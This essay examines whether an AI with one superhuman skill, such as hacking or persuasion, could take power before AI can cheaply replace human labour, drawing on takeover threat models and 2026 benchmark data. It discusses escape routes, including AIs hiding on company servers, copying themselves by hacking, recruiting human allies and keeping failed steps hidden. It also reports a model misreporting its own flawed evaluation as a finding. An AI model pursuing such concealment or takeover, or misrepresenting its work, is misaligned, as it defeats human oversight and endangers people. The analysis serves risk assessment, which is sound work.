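# Could an AI with One Superhuman Skill Defeat Humanity Before It Can Cheaply Replace Human Labour?

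## The question and the terms it depends on

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can outdo every human expert at one task and fail at another that most adults find easy. If this unevenness lasts as AI systems grow stronger, one of them might gain an outstanding skill, such as hacking, persuasion or scientific research, while people still do most of the world's work. Some writers on AI risk have asked whether an AI could use such a skill to take lasting power over humanity.

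The question is which of two thresholds AI will cross first. One is the ability to defeat humanity, meaning to gain control that humans cannot reverse, whether or not anyone dies. The other is broad labour replacement, the point at which AI and robots can do most human jobs, mental and physical, more cheaply than people. Under this definition, a machine that can do a nurse's job at ten times a nurse's wage has not replaced nurses.

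### Why the order matters

Many forecasters gauge AI progress by its economic effects. *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, collects examples. Ajeya Cotra defined "transformative" AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if everyone who could profit from it used it. Paul Christiano judged the speed of the transition by whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Others had told Kokotajlo that transformative AI must be at least five years away, because otherwise its economic effects would already be visible.

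Such gauges would work for some routes to AI control. Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) describes one in which firms replace workers with machines because the machines are cheaper, faster or more accurate, and hand over more responsibility as the machines improve, until AI systems run large parts of society. People could track this process in employment figures, even if they failed to stop it.

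If the ability to defeat humanity comes first, the same figures would look ordinary until it was too late, so steady growth and full employment are weak evidence of safety. A government that planned to act once unemployment passed some level would not have acted in time. Kokotajlo considers this order reasonably likely, partly because the skills that win a political or military struggle may differ from those that speed up growth. He does not call his arguments conclusive, and he allows that humans might lose control just as growth accelerates, or years afterwards. He also agrees that the market value of the leading AI companies would be a much better gauge than output, presumably because investors' expectations would change before output did.

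### Where the idea comes from

The usual terms for this idea come from chapter 6 of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. The table follows his list and the plainer wording of *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter.

| Superpower | What an AI could do with it |
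|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raise its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Reach distant goals and overcome intelligent opposition |
| Social manipulation | Win human support, talk its way out of confinement, sway governments |
| Hacking | Steal computing power and money, escape confinement, seize infrastructure |
| Technology research | Create weapons, surveillance systems and space transport |
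| Economic productivity | Earn money to buy influence, services and hardware |

Of Bostrom's six superpowers, economic productivity is the closest to broad labour replacement. In his terms, the question is roughly whether an AI could defeat humanity with only one of the other five before AI acquires economic productivity.

Under Bostrom's definition, an agent has a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation at a task, so at most one agent can hold a given superpower at a time. A narrow advantage is more modest. A system has one if it is far better than the best human groups in one domain but below human level in many others. Arbital's *Superintelligent* uses a scale that runs from subhuman through par-human to strongly superhuman and finally optimal. On that scale, such a system would be strongly superhuman in one domain and subhuman in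 many others. Even optimal performance does not always bring power. A machine that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly still cannot beat a competent human, because a competent player can always force a draw.

Bostrom was unsure that an AI with such uneven abilities could exist for long. He suspected that building an AI with any one of the superpowers would be as hard as building one with the full range of human abilities. He could imagine an engineering AI that invented revolutionary machinery and had no other talent, but he added that even this system might need broad abilities to interpret requests, cope with malfunctions and procure materials. He also thought that some superpowers would let an AI acquire the rest, in which case it would not stay narrow for long.

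The computer scientist Ernest Davis challenged the link between intelligence and power more generally. Bostrom had attributed human dominance to a slight expansion of the mental faculties that other animals have. Davis replied, in a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, that a much larger growth in brains before humans appeared had brought no such gain in power. He suggested that a superintelligence might stand to people as an elephant stands to a mouse. His objection does not rule out that a single skill could bring power, but anyone who claims that it would has to show this for each skill rather than assume it.

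For example, in the comments under the guide, one reader imagined an AI that was superhuman only at trading shares and that gathered trillions of dollars for its owners. Such an AI could use its skill only through markets that people can close. Another reader answered that the world would close the electronic markets before it tolerated such dominance, and would make buyers turn up in person and sign on paper.

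Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), argued that an AI could be dangerous without general superintelligence if it had certain skills, which he called crucial capabilities. He concentrated on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, and expected that there were more. People worry about superintelligence, he pointed out, because it is assumed to have the abilities a takeover requires. An AI with only those abilities would be just as much of a concern, and anyone watching only for superintelligence might miss it. Because an AI would have to surpass people only in the abilities that decide the contest, the argument also undercuts the common objection that superintelligence is nothing to fear since intelligence has many dimensions.

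In the longer chapter behind that post, which has appeared in Polish as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (2024), Sotala put the danger level at the point where an AI's offensive ability in some key domain is enough to overcome existing defences. That level changes as defences improve or decay. It need not be superhuman, since someone of ordinary intelligence who commands a nuclear arsenal could start a world war. In that example, though, the person's position substitutes for skill, and an AI would first have to reach that position.

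Sotala's argument gives limited support to the idea of an early takeover, for two reasons. He was writing mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human breadth, although he noted that crucial capabilities could emerge at any stage between narrow systems and AGI. He also presented these capabilities chiefly as a way for an AI to do enormous damage rather than to rule.

### Four meanings of "defeat"

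Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a technological or other advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination. Sotala thought this too strict a test of danger, because an AI that destroyed civilisation and perished in the process would cause a catastrophe without ever dominating the world. He therefore introduced the term major strategic advantage for an advantage large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society without necessarily allowing domination. He defined a catastrophic risk as one that could seriously damage human well-being across the globe and kill ten million people or more.

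Ten million people is about one in eight hundred of the world's population. That is very far from world domination, but writers use "defeat" and "takeover" for outcomes across that whole range. At least four of these outcomes need separating, because the same AI could be capable of one and nowhere near capable of another.

A catastrophe that humans survive requires the least capability from an AI, and the case that one skill would be enough is easiest to make there. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that the first society-wide risks will probably come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere. It gives the example of a malicious expert who uses a model with strong biological abilities to develop a new weapon. But the article puts loss of control among the risks that depend on AGI. Sotala suggested that a survivable catastrophe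 might weaken institutions and make long-term planning harder, so that the next AI to escape control would do more harm.

Extinction is far harder to achieve, because even remote or well-protected people would have to die. The AI would not need to govern anyone, but if it meant to survive, it would need machines and a power supply that could keep running without people. An AI indifferent to its own survival could do without these, though nobody would be in control afterwards, so the result would not be defeat in the strict sense.

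In the strict sense, defeating humanity means gaining lasting control over it. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* observes that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, perhaps requiring safety from every existing and future attack. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* gives a more testable definition, in which an actor can, on its own, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than it has while continuing to develop its own. Pimpale also requires that the actor plausibly be willing to use the advantage, so a weapon that would kill 99 per cent of humanity might count for a terrorist group but not for a democracy. This condition mixes willingness with ability, and the question about thresholds is clearer without it. A group of people could also hold such an advantage. *Narrow AI Nanny*, which credits Sotala with the idea of strategic advantage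 before superintelligence, explores how people might gain one through narrow AI and use it to stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

Lasting control could be as bad as extinction. The Oxford philosopher Bales (2025) cites Toby Ord's examples of existential catastrophes that leave survivors, including a permanent and dystopian dictatorship.

The remaining outcome is a point of no return, the time when humans lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that this date is the one that matters for preventing a takeover, and that it may come years before any AI visibly holds power. In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to make it safe and competitors will soon release their own. In another, weak and narrow systems earn so much money that political resistance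 blocks any slowdown. In a third, AI is capable only at persuasion, but rival factions have used it so heavily that public debate has broken down and no government will take the danger seriously.

Of the examples in Kokotajlo's list, persuasion comes closest to a success for one skill, and it requires much less of the AI than conquest would. It is also a somewhat different scenario, because the people who use the tools do the damage and no AI has yet gained control of anything. Kokotajlo adds that influence might be lost gradually over several years, which would make the point of no return hard to recognise even for someone looking for it. Showing that one skill could bring about that point, or a survivable catastrophe, therefore doesn't show that it could give an AI lasting control.

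### The steps of the argument

The question concerns ability. Whether an AI would want power is a separate premise, and the argument takes it as given. Sotala draws the same line between a claim about capability and a claim about values, but notes one place where they meet. Following a simple model of Carl Shulman's, he writes that a rational AI attacks if

P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation),

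where P is the AI's own estimate of its chance of winning and U is the value it places on each result. Suppose, purely for illustration, that success is worth 100 to it, failure 0 and continued cooperation 60. It then attacks only if it rates its chances above 60 per cent. If it expects its makers to replace it soon, cooperation might be worth only 5, and a chance of just over 5 per cent would do. An early attack would therefore not show that the attacker was able to win.

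*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) complains that the literature has few concrete, step-by-step accounts of how AI could get from its current abilities to a catastrophic threat. Setting the steps out makes the argument easier to test, and also shows how much it has to carry. As the EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains, a disaster that requires several conditions together can be no more probable than the least probable of them. Six steps that each had an 80 per cent chance, given the ones before, would all hold about 26 per cent of the time. Sotala objects to treating AI risk in general as one such chain, because there are several routes to disaster and blocking one leaves the others open. His objection applies within the steps below, where hacking might serve if persuasion failed. But a takeover through one skill,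 before broad labour replacement, still requires every step to hold in some form:

1. AI skills stay uneven for long enough that some system gains a narrow advantage while people still do most jobs more cheaply than machines.
2. The skill gives the system power over people, against the defences that exist at the time, and more than just the means to do damage.
3. The system already has the other skills that a takeover requires, learns them in time, or obtains them from people and other machines.
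4. People keep supplying the labour, electricity and hardware that the system depends on, knowingly or not, until it can do without them or hold them securely under its control.
5. The lead lasts. Neither rival AI systems nor human defenders catch up before the system's control becomes irreversible.
6. All of this happens before broad labour replacement. This condition pulls against the third step, because a system that can quickly learn whatever it lacks could probably learn most human jobs as well.

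## How uneven AI skills are, and why

A takeover through one skill could come early only if AI skills are uneven and stay uneven for some time. In late 2026 they are clearly uneven. AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics in the second half of the year, including one in Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei. OpenAI, whose model produced the proof, has not released the 1,147-page written version, but a computer has checked a formal version, and Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI have affirmed it. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model scores 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. Yet no model has done the everyday tasks of one research organisation to the standard the organisation sets for its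 staff.

### The gap between proofs and paid work

Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had about the context a new employee would get, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt at each task without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by hand, using the criteria they apply to human work. A score of 100 per cent means that Epoch AI would be content to hand the task over to the model.

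The top-scoring models in October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn against reading this as two-thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier criteria and missed the harder ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was evaluating so little output that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's house style to follow, but it drew a chart too cluttered to make its point clear. The models did better at coding and data analysis, where the task is clear from the start.

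Epoch AI ran the test again in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

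Epoch AI had already removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step. If a test drops each task once models can do it, models will keep failing the test even as more of the work is automated. The rise from 65 to 82 per cent between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, if the two rounds are comparable, is probably a better guide to how long the gap will last.

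AI agents score lower on a wider sample of work. The Remote Labor Index, created by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, from architecture to video animation. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, they represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each. Human judges compare an AI agent's work with a professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index came out. Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of the models in Epoch AI's test, reached 15.8 per cent, the highest rate in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

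Broad labour replacement depends on cost as well as quality, and the index allows a rough estimate of cost. The Decoder, a technology news site, puts the combined value of the projects at $144,000, an average of $600. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each. If Fable 5 used its whole allowance every time, each acceptable result would cost about $950, more than the average project is worth, because roughly five attempts in six fail. Checking which results were acceptable would add to that cost. A client who knew which projects suited the AI would pay much less per acceptable result, but across the whole range of projects Fable 5 is not yet a cheap replacement for human labour.

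Even a high score would not show that an AI that can complete projects can also do a job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks in the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks are well defined and relatively self-contained. Employees often have to work out what needs doing.

Payroll records also indicate that broad labour replacement was still a long way off in mid-2026. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no evidence of widespread job displacement in data on millions of American workers up to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, however, employment was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The figure does not mean that 19 per cent of these young workers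 lost their jobs, and other differences between the occupations may explain some of the gap.

### What lifts one skill above the others

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and code. Later, they often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Reinforcement learning can improve a skill very quickly, but only if a computer can set, run and grade the task many thousands of times.

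Mathematics and programming suit this method almost perfectly. The web holds vast amounts of code and worked mathematics, so a pretrained model already solves some problems, which gives training successes to build on. Software can then check proofs and test programs without human help. Hacking has the same advantages, because there is plenty of freely available software to attack and confirming that an attack worked is far easier than devising one.

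By contrast, the Center for AI Safety had trouble replacing its human judges with an AI. It built an AI judge to inspect the deliverables as a client would, and tuned it on earlier models' work until its acceptance rate matched the human rate of about 3 per cent. The judge then accepted about 18 per cent of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, where people accepted 6 per cent, and 19 per cent of those by Claude Opus 4.8, where people accepted 8 per cent. In one bathroom design, GPT-5.5's 3D model was malformed, and it supplied an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a true rendering. A judge can catch this only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry. The Center used its judge for measurement, but a developer who used a similar judge to grade work during training would reward such fakes. That may be one reason why design has improved more slowly than mathematics.

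To become good at a skill, an AI also needs to be able to practise it quickly and many times. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments, and designed a service to tell equipment sellers about planned park and water projects. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had submitted it. He stopped before testing whether the model could run the business, which would have taken a year. A developer can repeat a coding exercise thousands of times in a day, but nobody can start thousands of real companies to learn which decisions make money.

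Commercial demand then influences which trainable skills developers work on. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark that covers only the fields where they expect the strongest models to be most valuable. They left out industries such as government and real estate, arguing that many tasks are already not worth the price of Fable 5.2. Their eleven fields include cybersecurity, biology, chip design, materials science and "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to improve AI, but not persuasion or political strategy. If they have judged the market correctly, demand will push AI's skill at hacking and technology research, two of the superpowers on Bostrom's list, ahead of its skill at most ordinary jobs.

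Long, loosely specified work has few of these advantages, although its length alone may not be the obstacle. Success rates on the Remote Labor Index do not fall as tasks take human professionals longer. Current models take minutes to finish some coding and digital art tasks that would take a person hours. But they fail at transcribing music and play-testing a real-time game, which a skilled professional can do quickly. For this range of work, the Center for AI Safety therefore rejects the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI, though it accepts the assumption for coding.

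Uneven skills also do more damage inside a job than an average score suggests. *On Jaggedness* (2026), an essay about AI's pronounced strengths and weaknesses relative to people, uses an economic model in which the output of a job is the product of how well each of its tasks gets done:

output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

Each q can be the chance of completing one task. Suppose an AI succeeds 99 per cent of the time at each of nineteen tasks and 30 per cent of the time at a twentieth. It completes the whole job about 25 per cent of the time. If a person who succeeds 95 per cent of the time takes over the weak task, the figure rises to about 78 per cent. Such skills are complementary, meaning that excellence in one cannot make up for failure in another.

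The essay's formula for a mixed team replaces each q with the better of the human's and the AI's, so firms can profit from a very uneven AI long before it can do a whole job. The gains stay small in jobs that are hard to divide, where every part a firm could hand over mixes tasks the AI does very well with tasks it does badly. Firms have a reason to reorganise such jobs, and the essay predicts that new sequences of tasks will appear in which AI is strong at every step and can work alone.

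### What pulls skills together

AI once looked like a collection of specialists, with each skill built separately. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, could only play Go. Language models changed this, because learning to predict legal judgments, chemistry textbooks and computer programs also teaches a model grammar, facts and patterns of reasoning that are useful elsewhere. Researchers call this transfer. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes how it allowed models trained on fairly ordinary web text to overtake the specialised systems that had dominated language tasks.

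Test scores suggest that AI models that are good at one skill still tend to be good at others. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, agreed almost as well as benchmarks from the same category. Epoch AI's summary gives correlations of 0.68 and 0.79 respectively, although its description of the method swaps the two figures.

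Epoch AI also used principal component analysis to measure how much of the variation in models' benchmark scores a single number could capture. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. Epoch AI used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated missing scores from the five nearest neighbours in the data. The first weighted sum, or component, captured about half the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for the hardest FrontierMath problems to 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions, so a model with a high value on this component tends to do better across the benchmarks.

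Most of the other half looks like noise. When Epoch AI compared the remaining components with those of random data of the same shape, only the second came close to standing out. It gives positive weight to office tasks and computer use, and negative weight to video, visual reasoning and the hardest mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five with the lowest all come from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on models that write code and act as agents, which did not make them exceptional at advanced mathematics.

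Some of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. If a school tested children aged four to sixteen on arithmetic, sprinting and vocabulary, the scores would correlate strongly because the older children would do better at all three. Epoch AI acknowledges the same effect in its own data, where one benchmark covers models from 2019 to 2025. Using the scores of similar models to fill in missing ones may also add to the agreement.

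The analysis also compares models only with one another, not with people, which is a more serious limit for the question of which threshold comes first. For example, three models might score 30, 60 and 90 on chess problems and 1, 2 and 3 on plumbing, on a scale where a competent person scores 50. The two sets of scores would correlate perfectly, so one number could describe each model, yet the best model would be far better than the person at chess and far worse at plumbing. A strong general factor among AI models is therefore compatible with very uneven skills relative to people.

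Epoch AI offers two explanations for the factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer can only improve them all together. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to raise each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but a developer could gain a narrow advantage only in the contingent one, by pushing a single skill as far as money allowed and leaving the rest where they were. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, as is developers' heavy spending on practice environments for particular industries, though Epoch AI notes that even this training might transfer widely.

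Tasks that developers have not trained models for would be a better test, and the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* is close to one. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90 per cent of runs at the basic difficulty. Models have less information about the sequel, which came out only in 2026, but GPT-6 Astra still wins 35 per cent of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, compared with about 95 per cent for top human players. This looks like skills transferring from other tasks, unless the companies trained the models on similar games.

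Recent models are only modestly better at some benchmarked subjects than at others. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. On the same scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, released a little over a year later, scores 150. The six-point gap between Astra's two scores would then correspond to perhaps four months of progress. Such conversions should be treated with caution because, as *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* explains, the size of a point depends on the statistical model's assumptions, and a tendency to score well on benchmarks is a distorted reflection of general capability.

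### Whether the best hackers are specialists

The sudden rise in one model's hacking ability helps test whether AI's strongest skills belong to narrow systems. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which had shown an alarming ability to attack computer systems. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks and that the skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* supports the explanation that the skill came from broad improvement. It uses Epoch AI's index, which combines many subjects, to argue that Anthropic made at least half a year of normal progress in two months.

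The rival explanation is that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview specifically to hack. The model made huge gains in hacking, substantial gains in software engineering and smaller gains in most other areas, as one would expect if Anthropic had used reinforcement learning on cyberattacks. This is conjecture from outside the company, and it conflicts with the reported account of how Anthropic trained the model. If the conjecture is right, competitors could copy the skill fairly easily by building the same practice environments. But even targeted training would have required broad ability first, because reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already gets right some of the time, and a model that could not program well would rarely have broken into anything.

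The best hacking models are also among the best overall. In Epoch AI's October figures, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first on both the general index and its cybersecurity version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model, with extra safeguards in Fable 5.1 that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. So the model that drew Epoch AI's cluttered chart also has the more dangerous skills that Anthropic withholds from general users.

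These models' weaknesses also don't resemble those of a machine with a single talent. Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "Jagged AGI" because it does expert-level work in very different subjects and fails mainly in taste and judgement. He asked it to make an enjoyable version of a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick's checks found no major errors in the research. But the first version was joyless and the next was a childish game, and the model noticed neither problem until he complained. These are one early user's impressions, and his definition of AGI leaves out physical work and dealing with other people, which many jobs require.

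The evidence from late 2026 suggests that AI systems are general but much better at some skills than others. This makes them very unlike the engineering AI that Bostrom imagined, which had one revolutionary talent and no other. AI may already have a specialised advantage over humans in mathematics, since it has solved problems that defeated the best human groups for decades but falls short of professional standards in most paid work. Still, most of its weaker skills are mediocre rather than absent.

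This generality helps an early takeover because a general system can back up its best skill with passable planning, writing and programming, which a pure specialist could not. It is also a hindrance, because training that improves the best skill tends to improve the others, so an AI may not have only one strong skill for long. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent in less than a year. *On Jaggedness* describes the gap between AI's best and worst performance as still growing, because the best keeps rising while the worst remains well below human level. If that pattern lasts, AI will far exceed people at its strongest skills by the time it can do their ordinary jobs.

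## Why taking power might require less than replacing human labour

An AI that far outdoes people at its best skills but can't do their ordinary jobs is not necessarily close to taking power. Anyone who argues that a takeover could come before AI replaces human labour has to show that taking power requires less than doing those jobs. Kokotajlo gives three reasons why it might. First, a single AI that is very expensive to run could be enough for politics or war, whereas employers replace workers only with machines that cost less. Second, politics and war might demand fewer skills than a whole economy does. Third, new products and factories take years to spread, while a war or a change of government can take less time.

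He starts by observing that faster growth and a loss of human control would both be effects of AI abilities, each following from its own set of abilities after its own delay. So anyone who expects the two to arrive together has to show that the sets of abilities are closely related and the delays are similar. That is a fair point about the burden of proof, but it doesn't favour either order. Whether AI takes power first depends on cost, breadth and delay.

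### What one expensive system could do

New AI abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems, and the price then falls as computing gets cheaper and methods improve. Kokotajlo imagines an AI that costs $1 million a day to run and holds the real power in a political faction. Most national governments and many companies could pay the $365 million a year this would cost. But if employers needed one such system for every worker, replacing a million workers would cost $365 trillion a year, more than three times world output. World output is about $100 trillion a year, according to Tom Davidson's report on the speed of AI progress for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker.

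The comparison understates the machine's value to employers, because it assumes that a machine worth $1 million a day to a politician does only one person's work. If it did the work of a thousand people, it would cost $1,000 a day per worker replaced, about as much as a well-paid software engineer. That would still be too expensive to replace most workers. Davidson estimates that about half of world output goes to labour, which comes to roughly $10,000 a year, or $27 a day, for each of the world's five billion people of working age. At $1,000 a day, the machine would cost more than thirty times that average.

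How much thinking a takeover requires also matters. In another of Kokotajlo's scenarios, an AI costs $10,000 for each hour of human-equivalent thought. It is better than people at science and at predicting human behaviour, but worse at recognising and handling objects. One such adviser, working 2,000 hours a year, would cost $20 million, and a staff of 20,000, the size of a large intelligence agency, would cost $400 billion. The cost argument therefore works if a few minds could plan the takeover and people or ordinary software would carry it out, but not if the plan needs thousands of AI negotiators, analysts and hackers at once. The AI also needs a sponsor, and a faction that spends $1 million a day on an adviser expects to stay in charge of it.

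AI systems can cost more than human workers on the hardest tasks they can do. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a chart from METR, an organisation that measures how long a software task AI models can complete. He divided the cost of running each model by the hours a person would need for the same task. At their most economical, the models cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour, against about $120 for a human engineer. But at the limit of its ability, OpenAI's o3 cost about $350 an hour and still failed half the time. Ord compares such results to Formula 1 racing, which shows what is possible rather than what is practical.

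If he is right, there is a stage at which AI can do a job but is too expensive for employers, as Kokotajlo's argument requires. But Ord warns that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and may be several times too high. His method also inflates the hourly rate, because it divides a budget large enough for a model's longest successes by the length of a much shorter task. In METR's data, successful runs near the limit of a model's ability have typically cost around 3 per cent of what a person would charge. In software, at least, AI's lack of ability has held back replacement more than its price has.

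Any such stage would also be temporary. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Watkins's *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up* (2026) compares this to model-year pricing, in which last year's abilities become cheap while the newest stay expensive. At Epoch AI's rates, a system that did one person's work for $1 million a day would match an engineer's pay after three to four and a half years, and the average worker's $27 a day after four and a half to six and a half.

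These figures assume that the trend continues, and Epoch AI gives reasons why it might not. Very small models may never have strong general abilities, and benchmarks may make cheap models look better than they are. A slower fall in prices would lengthen the interval. Several years is enough time for a political takeover if the first, expensive version can already carry one out. Outsiders might not notice such a system unless they knew what its results cost. This is another reason for evaluators to publish the price of running their benchmarks, as *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) recommends.

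### Hundreds of millions of ordinary minds

Kokotajlo's adviser is brilliant, rare and costly. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, reached a similar worry from nearly opposite assumptions. In his 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he sets superintelligence aside and supposes that AI can do only what a person working remotely from a computer can do. He argues that there could be an enormous number of such AIs.

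Developing a model takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ operations and that one copy then needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing used for training could therefore run copies for

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years. That is enough for 300 million copies working for a year, more than a hundred times the personnel of the American armed forces. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and do research on running more copies with the hardware they had, so their number might soon reach billions.

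People could switch off the servers, so the AIs would need computers beyond human reach. Karnofsky suggests that they might recruit human allies to rent property and machines for them, or use a company's servers while making them appear to be doing the company's work. From there they could develop weapons and infiltrate other systems. He assumes that the AIs coordinate with one another against humanity, and leaves the question of why they would to later essays.

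Karnofsky argues that AI could take over without first becoming vastly cleverer than people, which removes one common reason for dismissing the possibility. His argument gives less support to the idea that one skill could be enough, because the AIs he describes can do every job that a person can do from a desk and lack only bodies. Such a takeover could come before AI broadly replaces human labour, since nurses and electricians would still be working, but only after AI had become able to replace most office workers.

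The argument that AI copies could outnumber armies also conflicts with the argument from cost. If the training run cost $100 billion, running 300 million copies for a year would cost about the same, or roughly $330 per worker-year. At that price, employers could afford to replace nearly everyone who works at a computer. The same AI can't be both too expensive to hire and cheap enough to outnumber armies, so the two arguments describe different dangers, and their probabilities don't simply reinforce each other.

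Karnofsky considers a world in which people allow only a few human-level AIs to run. One of them might hack into enough servers to make some copies of itself, find a few allies and expand from there, with little competition for computing power. In this scenario, the AI could multiply through hacking alone, but each copy would have to need little enough computing power to run on stolen or rented machines.

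### How many steps one skill can carry

Kokotajlo presents the claim about breadth as a possibility. The skills that bring success in politics or war may be easier to develop than those that would accelerate the whole economy, and AI has surprised people before by acquiring skills that seemed hard before ones that seemed easy. This is reason enough not to rule out that the political or military skills will come first. To see how much a single skill could achieve, though, it helps to treat a takeover as a chain of steps that must all succeed, as *On Jaggedness* treats the tasks in a job.

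Suppose a takeover requires ten steps, and success at each is independent of success at the others. The takeover's chance of success is then the ten steps' chances multiplied together. The table shows this chance for several kinds of attacker. The numbers illustrate how the skills interact and are not estimates of any real AI's chances.

| Ten required steps | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|
| 90% at every step | 35% |
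| Certain success at one step, 50% at the other nine | 0.2% |
| The same, but hired people raise five of the nine weak steps to 90% | 3.7% |
| The same as the second row, with three tries at each weak step | 30% |
| Unlimited tries, but half of all failures expose the plan and end it | 2.6% |
| Unlimited tries, and one failure in ten exposes the plan and ends it | 42% |

An attacker that is merely good at everything is far more likely to succeed than one with a perfect skill and nine mediocre ones. The perfect skill can at most double the specialist's chance of success, by raising one factor from 50 to 100 per cent. Hired help helps much more, multiplying the chance by almost nineteen in the third row, but four weak steps still make failure very likely.

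Retries affect the attacker's chances most. An attacker that can try each weak step three times succeeds 30 per cent of the time, provided it loses nothing by failing and can resume from the last successful step. If every failure sent it back to the beginning, it would need 512 full attempts on average. *Agent economics* applies the same logic to paid work and concludes that, where an AI has a constant risk of failure, its cost per success grows exponentially with the length of the task, while a person's grows only linearly.

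Failures must also stay hidden, or at least look harmless. If half of them give the plan away, the attacker has only a 2.6 per cent chance of success, even with unlimited attempts. Skills whose failures can go unnoticed and are easy to deny, such as guessing passwords, therefore suit an early takeover better than skills whose failures are public, such as staging a coup.

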